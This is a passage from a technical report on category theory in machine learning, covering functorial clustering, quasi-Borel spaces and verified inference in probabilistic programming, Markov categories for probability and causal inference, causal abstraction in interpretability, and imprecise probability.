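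Their three-point example shows how a rival method fails. Let $AB = 5$, $BC = 4$ and $AC = 3$, and then shorten $AB$ to 2. Complete linkage measures the distance between clusters by their furthest members instead of their closest. At scale 3.5 the two methods give:

| Method | Clusters when $AB = 5$ | Clusters when $AB = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | $\{A, C\}$, $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B, C\}$ |
| Complete linkage | $\{A, C\}$, $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$, $\{C\}$ |

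Complete linkage has separated $A$ from $C$ even though no distance has grown. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance, does the same at scale 3.2. This isn't clearly a fault, since $B$ is now the closest point to $A$, and a practitioner who wants compact clusters may well prefer to pair $A$ with $B$ and leave $C$ out.

The theorem doesn't contradict Kleinberg's, because single linkage meets a weaker condition than his scale invariance. When the distances double, the scales at which it merges clusters also double, whereas Kleinberg requires the partition to stay the same. *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) proves that a functor that returns a single partition and is scale invariant in Kleinberg's sense must either put every point in its own cluster or put all the points in one cluster.

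### Chaining, and what practitioners gained

Single linkage is notorious for chaining. If two compact groups are 10 units apart, and neighbouring points inside each group are 1 unit apart, single linkage keeps the groups separate at every scale from 1 up to 10. But if nine stray points lie in a line between the groups, 1 unit apart, everything merges at scale 1, so no scale shows the two groups.

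Chaining follows from the choice of morphisms, which are maps that never increase distances. Such a map can send a thousand points to one, so a functor can't treat a dense group differently from a single stray point. Carlsson and Mémoli therefore also consider the case where maps must keep distinct points distinct, which allows many more methods. One such method links two points only if they belong to a set of three points that are all within 1 unit of each other. The line of stray points contains no such set, so it no longer joins the groups.

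Under this restriction, adding data can still merge existing clusters at a given scale but never split them, which is the guarantee practitioners are most likely to want. Carlsson and Mémoli also prove that any method defined by finitely many patterns like the trio is equivalent to single linkage on altered distances. Single-linkage software can therefore run all these methods once the distances are recomputed.

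Still, practitioners gained more understanding than capability. DBSCAN, a popular density-based method that resembles the trio rule, dates from 1996. Nicholas Jardine and Robin Sibson had also shown in 1971, without functors, that single linkage is the only method with a certain list of properties. Kleinberg says Jardine and Sibson's result holds mainly because one of the properties is a hidden optimisation criterion that only single linkage optimises. Carlsson and Mémoli's theorem rests on more natural conditions, but it supports using a method that many practitioners avoid for good reason.

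A September 2026 result makes single linkage look less special. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues adapt Kleinberg's requirements to methods that return a tree of nested clusters without recording the scale of each merge. They also require that renaming the points doesn't affect the tree. Uncountably many methods meet all these conditions. Consistency is easier to satisfy with trees because new subclusters can appear within an old cluster without replacing it.

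Their axioms use no category theory, so functors aren't needed to avoid Kleinberg's impossibility result. A version of single linkage that can merge several clusters at once satisfies the axioms, while the corresponding versions of complete, average and Ward linkage don't. But single linkage is only one of many methods that satisfy them, all of which recover clusters that are sufficiently well separated.

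### Later functorial work

*Rank-based linkage I* (2023) attributes the idea for a new clustering algorithm to Carlsson and Mémoli's approach. The algorithm works on comparisons, such as "$x$ is more like $y$ than $z$", instead of distances. *A Categorical Description of Hierarchical Topic Modelling* (2026) is closer to a restatement. Its clustering functor expresses the rule that a book belongs to a broad topic at least as strongly as to any of that topic's subtopics.

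*Functorial Manifold Learning* (Shiebler, 2020) describes UMAP and several older methods as functors that first cluster the data hierarchically and then produce a loss to minimise. For a broad class of methods, this leads to bounds on how much noise in the data can change the resulting plots. Such bounds are useful for reading a plot, but for UMAP they would have to apply to the effective loss, not just the published one.

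*Compositionality and Functorial Invariants in Machine Learning* (Shiebler, 2023) also extends the clustering theory to overlapping clusters. Among functors of this kind, single linkage produces the coarsest clusters. The finest come from maximal linkage, which requires all members of a cluster to be close to one another. Shiebler used the theory to derive new algorithms for both tasks and reports that they can outperform common alternatives on real data. The algorithms therefore count as tools in this report's sense, although far fewer people use them than use UMAP.

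## Giving exact meaning to probabilistic programs

In 2007, Corfield guessed that category theory would enter machine learning through probability. One example is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes a statistical model in code and general-purpose software does the inference. For years, people ran some of these programs without being able to say what mathematical object the answer was. Researchers gave a definition in 2017, and the correctness proofs for several inference systems now rely on it.

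### A program that returns a line

Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, start from a program that fits a straight line to five points. Theirs is in a language called Anglican. In plainer notation it reads:

```
s ← sample normal(0, 3)
b ← sample normal(0, 3)
f ← the function x ↦ s·x + b
observe 2.5 from normal(f(1), 0.5)
observe 3.8 from normal(f(2), 0.5)
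observe 4.5 from normal(f(3), 0.5)
observe 6.2 from normal(f(4), 0.5)
observe 8.0 from normal(f(5), 0.5)
return f
```

The first two lines draw a slope and an intercept at random, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Each "observe" line instead multiplies the run's weight by the probability density of a data point, given the run's slope and intercept. A run that draws slope 1.3 and intercept 1 gets about 195,000 times the weight of a run that draws slope 1 and the same intercept, because its line passes much closer to the data.

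Dividing every weight by the total gives the posterior, the distribution over lines given the data. In this example, we can calculate it exactly with algebra. The slope has mean 1.34 and standard deviation 0.16, and the intercept has mean 0.96 and standard deviation 0.52. Most models have no exact formula for the posterior, so the software must approximate it with an inference algorithm.

### Aumann's obstacle

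The program returns $f$, so its posterior is a distribution over functions from real numbers to real numbers. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to chosen subsets of a space, called measurable sets. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs it maps into that set also form a measurable set. To treat functions as random values, we must choose which sets of functions are measurable. This choice should at least let us apply a random function to a random input and assign a probability to the result being below 3, for example.

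Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that, whichever sets of functions one chooses as measurable, the operation that takes $f$ and $x$ and returns $f(x)$ isn't measurable. Roughly, any one choice limits how complicated the functions can be, and measurable functions have no such limit.

People could still run the program despite this. *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (2016) points out that ordinary measurable spaces are enough for first-order programs, which don't treat functions as data, and that a step-by-step account of how a program runs extends easily to programs that do. But those programs still lacked a compositional meaning. Earlier work had either banned functions as data or allowed only discrete distributions.

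### Quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues got around Aumann's theorem by starting from random variables instead of measurable sets. A quasi-Borel space is a set $X$ with a collection $M_X$ of functions from $\mathbb{R}$ to $X$, which serve as its random variables. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

- Every constant function is in $M_X$.
- If $\alpha$ is in $M_X$ and $g : \mathbb{R} \to \mathbb{R}$ is measurable, then $g;\alpha$ is in $M_X$.
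- If someone cuts $\mathbb{R}$ into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different member of $M_X$ on each piece, the combined function is in $M_X$.

A morphism from $X$ to $Y$ is a function that turns every random variable of $X$ into a random variable of $Y$. These morphisms themselves form a quasi-Borel space. A map $\alpha$ from $\mathbb{R}$ into this space is a random variable exactly when the map $(r, x) \mapsto \alpha(r)(x)$ is a morphism from $\mathbb{R} \times X$ to $Y$.

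The random line passes this test because a single real number $r$ can encode both the slope $s(r)$ and the intercept $b(r)$, and $(r, x) \mapsto s(r)\,x + b(r)$ is an ordinary measurable function of two numbers. A probability distribution on a quasi-Borel space is a random variable together with a distribution on $\mathbb{R}$, and two pairs count as equal if they assign the same probabilities. So the program's prior and posterior are both distributions on the space of functions, and applying $f$ to $x$ is a morphism.

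Aumann's theorem still holds, but it concerns the standard rule for pairs, which builds measurable sets of pairs from measurable sets of first and second entries. In a quasi-Borel space, a set of pairs is measurable if every random pair has a well-defined probability of landing in it. This rule makes more sets measurable, including some that are needed for applying a function to an input.

Nothing changes for everyday statistics. As *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes, the two theories agree on standard Borel spaces, which include the real line, countable sets and most of what statisticians use. The restriction is that all randomness must come from the real line or something equivalent to it. (*Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) allows other sources and drops the third condition.)

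The restriction also allowed Heunen and colleagues to prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for every quasi-Borel space. The theorem, a foundation of Bayesian statistics, says that any sequence of observations whose probabilities don't depend on their order could have come from picking a distribution at random and then drawing from it repeatedly. Dubins and Freedman had shown that this fails for some measurable spaces, but the counterexamples need sources of randomness that quasi-Borel spaces exclude. This report grades the result as a theorem, not just a restatement.

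They also say that the regression doesn't strictly need any of this. One can compute the posterior for $s$ and $b$ directly, without a distribution over functions. But that means rewriting the whole program, whereas in the version above the "observe" lines use only $f$, so a programmer who wants to fit a quadratic changes only the lines that define $f$. Anglican users already had that convenience, and quasi-Borel spaces justify it mathematically.

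### Which lines can swap places

Distributions on quasi-Borel spaces form a monad, like the distributions in the first section, and Heunen and colleagues prove that this monad is commutative. If $p$ is the distribution of $s$, $q$ is the distribution of $b$, and $k$ is what the rest of the program computes from them, then

$$\int\!\!\int k(s, b)\; q(db)\; p(ds) \;=\; \int\!\!\int k(s, b)\; p(ds)\; q(db)$$

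The left side draws $s$ first and the right side draws $b$ first. A compiler can therefore swap the first two lines of the regression program, or any two neighbouring draws where neither uses the other's result. The swapped program may print different numbers for a given random seed, but the distribution of its output is the same.

Not every monad allows this. Choosing from the list (1, 2) and then from (a, b) gives 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b, but choosing in the other order gives 1a, 2a, 1b, 2b, which is a different list.

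Removing a random draw that nothing uses leaves a program's distribution unchanged, and a monad with this property is called affine. An "observe" line has no output, but removing it discards a data point. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) proves that affine monads support lazy programs, which compute a value only when it is needed, and that other monads don't. LazyPPL, the accompanying Haskell library, therefore uses separate monads for sampling and scoring. Its users can define an infinite random sequence, and the library computes only the entries they look at. This unusual feature required new inference algorithms.

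### Proofs about inference algorithms

Errors in inference software are hard to notice because a wrong algorithm still runs without crashing and returns plausible numbers. Metropolis–Hastings, one of the most widely used methods, repeatedly proposes a move from one possible answer to another. It accepts each move with a probability that depends on the posterior probabilities of the two answers and on how often the algorithm proposes that move and its reverse. Suppose answer A has a posterior probability of 25% and B has 75%, and the algorithm always proposes leaving A but proposes leaving B only half the time. With the correct acceptance rule, the algorithm spends 75% of its steps at B. Without the correction for uneven proposals, it spends 86% of them there.

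Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues (2017) mention in *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* that an early version of "lightweight" Metropolis–Hastings, published in 2011 for probabilistic programs, had an incorrect acceptance rule. They aim to prove such algorithms correct by proving that each part is correct. They treat an inference algorithm as a series of steps that convert a program from one representation to another, such as a weighted sampler or a collection of partial runs. A step is valid if it preserves the distribution, and a chain of valid steps is valid. They use this to validate Sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many copies of a program and repeatedly duplicates the promising ones, and a general form of Metropolis–Hastings. The steps are functions that act on programs, so the proofs for continuous distributions need quasi-Borel spaces.

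Monad-bayes, a Haskell library from the same line of research, lets users assemble algorithms from parts in this way. The proofs cover the mathematical algorithm, so a mistake in the Haskell code could still produce wrong answers.

### Differentiating an average

Many machine learning methods adjust a parameter to improve an average over random outcomes, such as a robot's average reward. The automatic differentiation described earlier can get this wrong. *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. The loss is $0$ for heads and $-\theta/2$ for tails, so the average loss is $(\theta^2 - \theta)/2$. Its slope is $\theta - \tfrac12$, and it is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$.

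Ordinary automatic differentiation differentiates only the branch the program took. It returns 0 for heads and $-\tfrac12$ for tails, which averages to $-(1-\theta)/2$. This ignores that raising $\theta$ makes tails, the branch that yields the gain, less likely. At $\theta = 0.8$ it gives a slope of −0.1 when the true slope is 0.3, so an optimiser would keep raising $\theta$ to 1, where the gain has vanished.

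Statisticians have long known remedies. One, REINFORCE, adds a term to each outcome's answer, equal to the cost multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of the outcome's probability changes with $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.8$, this changes the answer for tails from −0.5 to 1.5. Tails comes up 20% of the time, so the average is now 0.3, the correct value. Practitioners usually derive such corrections by hand for each model.

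ADEV automates these remedies and lets a programmer choose a different one for each random draw. It treats a draw as an operation that takes the rest of the program as input and averages the result over all the draw's possible values. This makes even a coin flip a higher-order function, so the theory of function spaces matters even for programs that contain no random functions. Its correctness proof extends the "valid pairs" argument that Huot, Staton and Vákár used for programs without randomness.

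Lew and colleagues prove that the transformed program's average output is exactly the derivative of the original program's average, provided that the averages are finite and the derivative can be swapped with an integral. The swap can fail for continuous distributions, so ADEV can write out that condition for the user to check. The theorem does not account for rounding errors. The first implementation was a few dozen lines of Haskell, with no experiments.

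### From a proof to a usable system

In *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*, Becker, Lew and colleagues (2024) turned ADEV into practical software. Variational inference approximates a posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simpler distribution until it fits well, which requires gradients of averages. In their system, genjax.vi, the user writes the model, the approximating distribution and the measure of fit as programs, and genjax.vi derives the gradient. They prove that the gradients are unbiased, meaning correct on average, under conditions like ADEV's.

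Pyro, a popular rival, can give biased gradients. Suppose a program draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and scores 1 point if $x$ is positive. At $\theta = 0$, the average score rises by 0.40 per unit of $\theta$. But in any single run, a small change in $\theta$ almost never changes whether $x$ is positive, so a method that differentiates through $x$ gives a gradient of zero. Pyro's default method assumes that the model has no jumps of this kind. Gen, an earlier system from the same research group, makes a different assumption, which fails when a program learns the endpoints of a uniform distribution.

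Genjax.vi's type rules forbid both mistakes. They distinguish real numbers that a program must use smoothly from ones it may use in any way. A draw that relies on differentiating through $x$ returns the first kind, and the comparison "is $x$ less than $k$?" accepts only the second, so a program that combines the two doesn't type-check until its author picks another method for that draw. The rules also reject some safe uses of ReLU, and users may ignore the rules. They don't check that the measure of fit is finite or that the derivative and integral can be swapped, so the user must check those parts of the theorem.

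Becker and colleagues compared the time per gradient with hand-written JAX code for the same model:

| Batch size | genjax.vi (ms) | Hand-written (ms) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 22% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 38% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 512 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 4% |
| 1,024 | 1.58 | 1.07 | 48% |

The reported overhead of around 3–10% matches only two of the table's five rows. The timings are also very noisy, with a spread of ±1.13 ms on the largest entry, so the table isn't enough to determine the overhead.

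They also trained a model that finds digits scattered across an image. With the same estimator, one pass through the data took genjax.vi 1.52 seconds and Pyro 12.28 seconds. Pyro runs on PyTorch and genjax.vi on JAX, which compiles the whole computation for the GPU, and that difference may explain much of the eightfold gap. Better evidence for the design is that genjax.vi's best estimator on average, which Pyro can't express, converged about ten times as fast as the one Pyro recommends. On a toy problem, genjax.vi was also compared with NumPyro, Pyro's JAX-based sibling, using two measures of fit that both support. It tied on one and did very slightly worse on the other, then got a better result with a measure that neither Pyro nor NumPyro supports.

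### GenJAX in 2026

*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, January 2026) presents the latest version of the system, a compiler called GenJAX. It focuses on running thousands of copies of a program at once on a GPU. JAX already has an operation for this, vmap, but when the code already contains a random seed, vmap can give every copy the same random draw. The output then looks like thousands of separate samples but contains no more information than one.

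GenJAX leaves each draw as an abstract "sample" instruction until it has made the copies, then assigns seeds. Becker and colleagues prove that the vectorised program produces independent samples from the right distribution. JAX programmers can avoid the problem by splitting the seed themselves, so the theorem's practical value is that users no longer have to remember to do this.

On a simple test, inferring the bias of a coin from 50 flips, GenJAX took 100.1% as long as hand-written JAX code, which is a strong baseline. GenJAX counts as a tool by the report's grades, and the result shows that its abstractions need not slow a program down. The test provides little evidence about harder models, for which Becker and colleagues rely on case studies such as locating a robot from simulated laser measurements.

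GenJAX also raises the question of how much of the theory a practical system needs. Its formal semantics uses quasi-Borel spaces, but a probabilistic program in its core language can return only numbers, arrays and records of them. This excludes the program at the start of this section, which returns a random function and which ordinary measure theory can't handle. GenJAX's regression example returns three coefficients instead. The semantics still needs function spaces because programs can take other programs as inputs.

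### What the theory prevented, and who uses it

Stan, Pyro and NumPyro were all developed without quasi-Borel spaces. Stan hardly needed them, because its unknowns are numbers, vectors and matrices, which ordinary measure theory covers. *Pyro* (2018) describes a far more permissive language, in which programs are Python functions with two extra instructions. Users can write almost anything, including models that break the assumptions of Pyro's main inference method.

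*Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows that people do write such models. It describes running an automatic checker on eight representative examples from Pyro's website. The checker found a bug in one and a non-standard use of the inference engine in another, and passed the other six. This is better evidence of real errors than the proofs above, because the examples were published code that people were copying. It also suggests that checking programs in the language people already use would be an easier remedy. Becker and colleagues' 2024 paper describes such checkers as covering specific properties in somewhat restricted languages, while its own theorem covers the whole process from model to gradient.

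The theory has ruled out certain gradient errors for people who use genjax.vi and respect its types, and the repeated-seed error for GenJAX users. Someone could probably have designed both safeguards without quasi-Borel spaces, but it would have been much harder to prove that they suffice for every program in the language, including programs that take other programs as inputs.

Other approaches also lead to such proofs. *Semantics of higher-order probabilistic programs with conditioning* (2019) uses Banach spaces, a standard tool of mathematical analysis. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (October 2026) works within standard Borel spaces to derive posteriors that inference algorithms can use directly. It calls quasi-Borel spaces complementary to its approach.

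Quasi-Borel spaces have nevertheless become a common starting point among programming-language theorists. In June and July 2026 alone, three papers used them to define what programs mean: *Compositional Generator Equivalence*, *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, and *GradInf*, which recasts gradient estimation as inference. In October, *Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* combined them with a theory of smooth functions. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, from November, cites several program logics that others have built on quasi-Borel spaces.

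Practising scientists mostly use other software. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a package for fitting scientific simulators to data, says physicists and statisticians have widely adopted NumPyro and the sampling library BlackJAX, and its overview of JAX inference tools doesn't mention GenJAX. Becker and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that Pyro had perhaps the most mature support for variational inference, and that genjax.vi still lacked some of its methods for reducing gradient noise.

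## Probability and causation in string diagrams

A compiler can swap two independent random draws, or delete an unused one, whatever their distributions. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, asks how much of probability and statistics follows from rules like these. Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code, and proposes Markov categories as the higher-level language. Markov categories have since become a common setting for work on causation too, where they compete with computer scientist Judea Pearl's graphical methods, which practitioners already use.

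### Copying and discarding

A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object $X$ has two extra morphisms, $copy_X : X \to X \otimes X$ and $del_X : X \to I$, where $I$ is the unit object that stands for no data. In a string diagram, copying splits a wire in two and discarding ends it. Copying a value and discarding one copy must change nothing, and the copies must be interchangeable. Every morphism $f : X \to Y$ must also satisfy

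$$f ; del_Y = del_X$$

so running a process and throwing away its output is the same as never running it. For random processes, as *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) explains, this means that the probabilities of the outputs add up to 1 for every input.

In the simplest example, the objects are finite sets and a morphism is a table of probabilities $f(y|x)$, one for each input $x$ and output $y$. Composing two morphisms sums over the values on the wire between them, and a morphism with no input is a probability distribution. Other Markov categories cover continuous variables, linear maps with Gaussian noise, and morphisms that record only which outputs are possible. Commutative affine monads, including the one on quasi-Borel spaces, supply more examples. A proof that uses only the Markov category axioms holds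 in all of them.

A morphism $f$ is deterministic if running it and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running it on each copy: $f ; copy_Y = copy_X ; (f \otimes f)$. A fair coin toss fails this test. Tossing once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, while tossing twice gives each of the four pairs a quarter of the time.

A Markov category has conditionals if every process with two outputs can produce one output first and then use it, together with the original input, to produce the other. For finite sets, this is the formula $p(x, y|a) = p(x|y, a)\,p(y|a)$. Conditionals also exist for Gaussian processes and on standard Borel spaces, but not on all measurable spaces. Two outputs $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if one can draw their joint distribution as a box that produces $Z$, with copies of $Z$ going into two separate boxes,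 one for $X$ and one for $Y$.

### Bayes' rule as a redrawn diagram

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. In the diagram, a *prior* box with no input produces a patient's condition, and a *test* box turns a condition into a result.

| Step in the diagram | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Run *prior* | sick 0.01, healthy 0.99 |
| Copy the condition and run *test* on one copy | sick and positive 0.009, sick and negative 0.001, healthy and positive 0.0495, healthy and negative 0.9405 |
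| Discard the condition | positive 0.0585, negative 0.9415 |
| Redraw the second step so that the result comes first and a new box produces the condition from it | sick given positive 0.009/0.0585 = 15.4%, sick given negative 0.001/0.9415 = 0.1% |

The new box is the Bayesian inverse of *test*. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) defines Bayesian inverses in any Markov category by the same equation, which requires the two ways of drawing the joint distribution to agree. The inverse depends on the prior as well as the test, and the equation does not determine it for results that never occur.

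One of Pearl's networks with two nodes would do the same arithmetic, but the diagram has the advantage of not needing numbers. If all we know is that sick patients always test positive and healthy ones may get either result, the same redrawing shows that a negative result rules out the disease and that a patient who tests positive could be sick or healthy.

### Old theorems from new axioms

A statistic is a summary of data. It is sufficient if, once we know its value, the rest of the data provides no more information about the unknown parameter. For 100 tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, because every order of 60 heads and 40 tails is equally likely whatever the bias. Fritz proves abstract versions of three classical theorems about such statistics:

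- The Fisher–Neyman theorem characterises sufficient statistics by a way of factorising the distribution. Fritz calls the abstract version a close relative of it and checks that it gives the usual factorisation for finite sets.
- By Basu's theorem, a complete sufficient statistic is independent of any statistic whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. (Complete means, roughly, that no function of the statistic has the same average for every parameter value unless it is constant.) For two measurements with the same unknown mean and known Gaussian noise, the average is therefore independent of the difference.
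- By Bahadur's theorem, if some sufficient statistic compresses the data as far as possible, then every complete sufficient statistic does.

For ordinary statistics, these are new proofs of known results. They extend those results because one proof covers several kinds of probability, including random processes that unfold over time. Fritz also expected the framework to help with new theorems in statistics, but the paper's clearest new result is about the theory itself. Fritz proves that Bayesian inversion respects both ways of composing processes, which Clerc and colleagues had left as an open question.

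De Finetti's theorem, which Heunen and colleagues had proved for quasi-Borel spaces, has a similar history. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw we return the ball along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red, red, blue is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and the chance of blue, red, red is also $\frac1{12}$. The order of the colours never affects the probability, so by de Finetti's theorem an infinite sequence of draws has the same distribution as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random. *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and Perrone, 2021) proves the theorem for any Markov category that has conditionals, objects representing spaces of distributions, and countable sequences.

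On standard Borel spaces, this reproves the usual theorem and extends it to sequences whose distribution depends on an input. Fritz and colleagues believed nobody had published this extension before. Their theorem is more general, but they knew of no other Markov category in which it would give an entirely new result.

*The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability* (Rischel, 2025) proves that probability on standard Borel spaces is the most basic Markov category with a fair coin flip, countable products and a few other properties. The theorem is evidence that the axioms are well chosen, though it doesn't help anyone analyse data.

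### Finding independence by cutting wires

Pearl represents a causal model as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. For example, the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, and both affect whether the grass is wet. Pearl's d-separation criterion determines which conditional independences follow from the graph.

To apply it, we check every path between two variables, following arrows in either direction. If two of the path's arrows point into the same variable, the path is blocked there unless we know that variable or something it affects. Any other variable along the way blocks the path only if we know it. So sprinkler and rain are independent once we know the season. They become dependent if we also learn that the grass is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

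*The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) replaces the rules about arrows with an operation on the string diagram. We discard every wire that isn't part of the question, cut the wires of the known variables, and check whether the two variables are still connected. In the example, discarding the wet-grass wire removes the box that produced it, by the discarding axiom. Cutting the season wire then leaves sprinkler and rain in separate pieces. If we know whether the grass is wet, its box has to stay, and sprinkler and rain remain connected through it.

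They prove that this test agrees with Pearl's on every graph of the kind he uses. Statisticians already had a test based on connectedness, but theirs needs an extra step that joins variables with a common effect.

Fritz and Klingler's main theorem applies to diagrams in which every variable is observed and each box appears only once. If the Markov category has conditionals, a process fits such a diagram exactly when it has all the independences found by cutting wires in the diagram. This extends the classical criterion to models with inputs, to boxes with several outputs and to possibilities instead of probabilities. The theorem adds less for ordinary probability, because Forré and Mooij had covered standard Borel spaces in 2017, and Fritz and Klingler acknowledge that workarounds can handle inputs and multiple outputs in Pearl's graphs. They leave open whether the full equivalence holds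 when a box appears several times, as it does in a model that repeats the same step at each moment.

### Interventions

Pearl distinguishes seeing that someone smokes from making them smoke. Suppose half the population carries a gene that affects both smoking and cancer. Of the carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The cancer rates are:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
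| Without the gene | 10% | 20% |
| With the gene | 30% | 40% |

Smoking adds 10 percentage points in each row. But 80% of smokers carry the gene, so their overall rate is $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 36\%$, while the rate for non-smokers is 14%. The observed gap of 22 points is more than twice the causal effect.

*Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) describes an intervention as an operation on the diagram. An intervention that makes everyone smoke cuts the wire from the gene into the *smoking* box and replaces the box with one that always outputs "smokes". The gene still feeds into *cancer*, so the new diagram gives a cancer risk of $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 30\%$. Making nobody smoke gives 20%, and the difference is the correct 10 points.

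Pearl had long represented interventions by deleting the arrows into a variable. Jacobs and colleagues express this surgery as a functor from diagrams to diagrams. A second functor then assigns the probabilities, which keeps the causal assumptions separate from the data.

Calculating an effect is harder when nobody has measured the gene. Jacobs and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible, and *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) derives a general form of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed data. Pearl's original rules can already be used to derive a formula for an effect whenever the graph allows one, so an epidemiologist who uses them would gain little from switching to string diagrams.

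Jia and colleagues write in their survey that ordinary categorical designs can't fully capture causality, and they look to topos theory instead. That seems too pessimistic about interventions, which surgery on string diagrams represents using only functors. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) extends the translation of Pearl's framework.

### Simplifying a causal model

Pearl's methods usually take the variables as given, but the same system may have several useful descriptions. A doctor might record total cholesterol instead of its two main types, LDL and HDL. This can mislead, because raising LDL and raising HDL can have opposite effects on the heart even if they raise the total by the same amount.

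A causal abstraction is a pair of models with a map $\tau$ from detailed values to simplified ones. If $Q_L$ predicts the result of an intervention in the detailed model and $Q_H$ does so in the simplified one, the two are consistent when

$$\tau_X ; Q_H = Q_L ; \tau_Y$$

When a simplified causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one, simplifying an intervention and then predicting its effect gives the same answer as predicting the effect in detail and then simplifying the result. This condition is the equation for a natural transformation. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use it to unify several definitions that causality researchers had developed without category theory. They also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the simplified model must match a group of mechanisms in the detailed one.

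Exact consistency is rare, so the size of the error matters. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sides of the equation. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) takes this measure from earlier work by Rischel. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The error of the abstraction is the largest distance over all interventions.

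Suppose the simplified model predicts a 20% risk of heart disease for high total cholesterol, while the detailed model gives 30% if the cause is LDL and 10% if it is HDL. The base-2 Jensen-Shannon distances between the simplified prediction and these two are 0.10 and 0.12, and the error is the larger distance, 0.12.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that such errors compose, so if someone simplifies a model twice, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors. A further simplification with an error of 0.05 would bring the total here to at most 0.17, with no need to compare the final model with the original. Pearl's graphs don't provide this guarantee, so this result adds more to his methods than any other causal result here. However, the worst-case error over all interventions can be far larger than the error for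 the few interventions anyone plans to make.

### Interpreting neural networks

Causal abstraction can also define what it means to understand a neural network. The network is the detailed model, and a short algorithm that a person can follow is the simplified one. The algorithm explains the network if interventions on the network's internal values have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Lorenz and Tull cite work that applies causal abstraction to neural networks, but that work didn't come from category theory, and their own paper's contributions are theoretical.

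*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) starts from a string diagram and treats a model as a functor that assigns a concrete computation to every box. An interpretation then gives human meanings to some of the wires and boxes. A model is compositionally interpretable if enough of them are interpreted for a person to reason with the diagram. Decision trees, linear models and causal models can qualify. For instance, if no path in the diagram connects an applicant's postcode to a loan decision, the postcode can't affect the decision.

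Transformers can be drawn in the same way, but Tull and colleagues point out that their internal parts, such as attention heads, typically have no meaning. The diagram of a transformer is therefore exact but explains very little. They leave open the difficult problem of how to train models whose parts do have meanings.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to automate the search for explanations. Their method would redraw a trained network as a diagram of simpler parts that computes the same function, and select the diagram with the shortest total description. They prove that a shorter description gives a more concise explanation, provided the measure of length never ranks a harder-to-interpret model as shorter. The proof therefore assumes the main point in question, that compression makes a network easier to understand. The paper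 appeared at a workshop and leaves practical tools to future work.

Gauderis and colleagues also report a serious objection that Sutter and colleagues raised to causal abstraction. If the map $\tau$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be matched to any network. The equation for a natural transformation doesn't prevent this, so researchers have to restrict $\tau$ in some other way, for example by requiring it to be linear.

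The closest thing to a test of diagrams on a real model used Penrose diagrams, an older notation that physicists developed for calculations with tensors. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Taylor used them in 2024 to reverse-engineer parts of trained transformers, including induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The same paper criticises the string-diagram work for lacking the tensor operations needed to translate a diagram directly into PyTorch. String diagrams have so far contributed definitions to interpretability, but I know of no discovery about a trained network that depended on them.

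### When only bounds are known

Everything so far assumes that someone can assign an exact value to each probability. Imprecise probability instead works with a set of distributions, any of which might be right. This is useful for a safety specification that has to bound the chance of harm without relying on a single model.

In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) explain why imprecise probability is hard to combine with string diagrams. Their examples use a fair coin and "Knightian" urns, which contain balls marked true or false in unknown proportions. Suppose a program tosses the coin and draws from one urn. The outcome is red if the draw is true; otherwise it is green for heads and blue for tails. Whatever the urn contains, green and blue are equally likely, so a bet that wins £1 on green and loses £1 on blue has an expected value of exactly zero.

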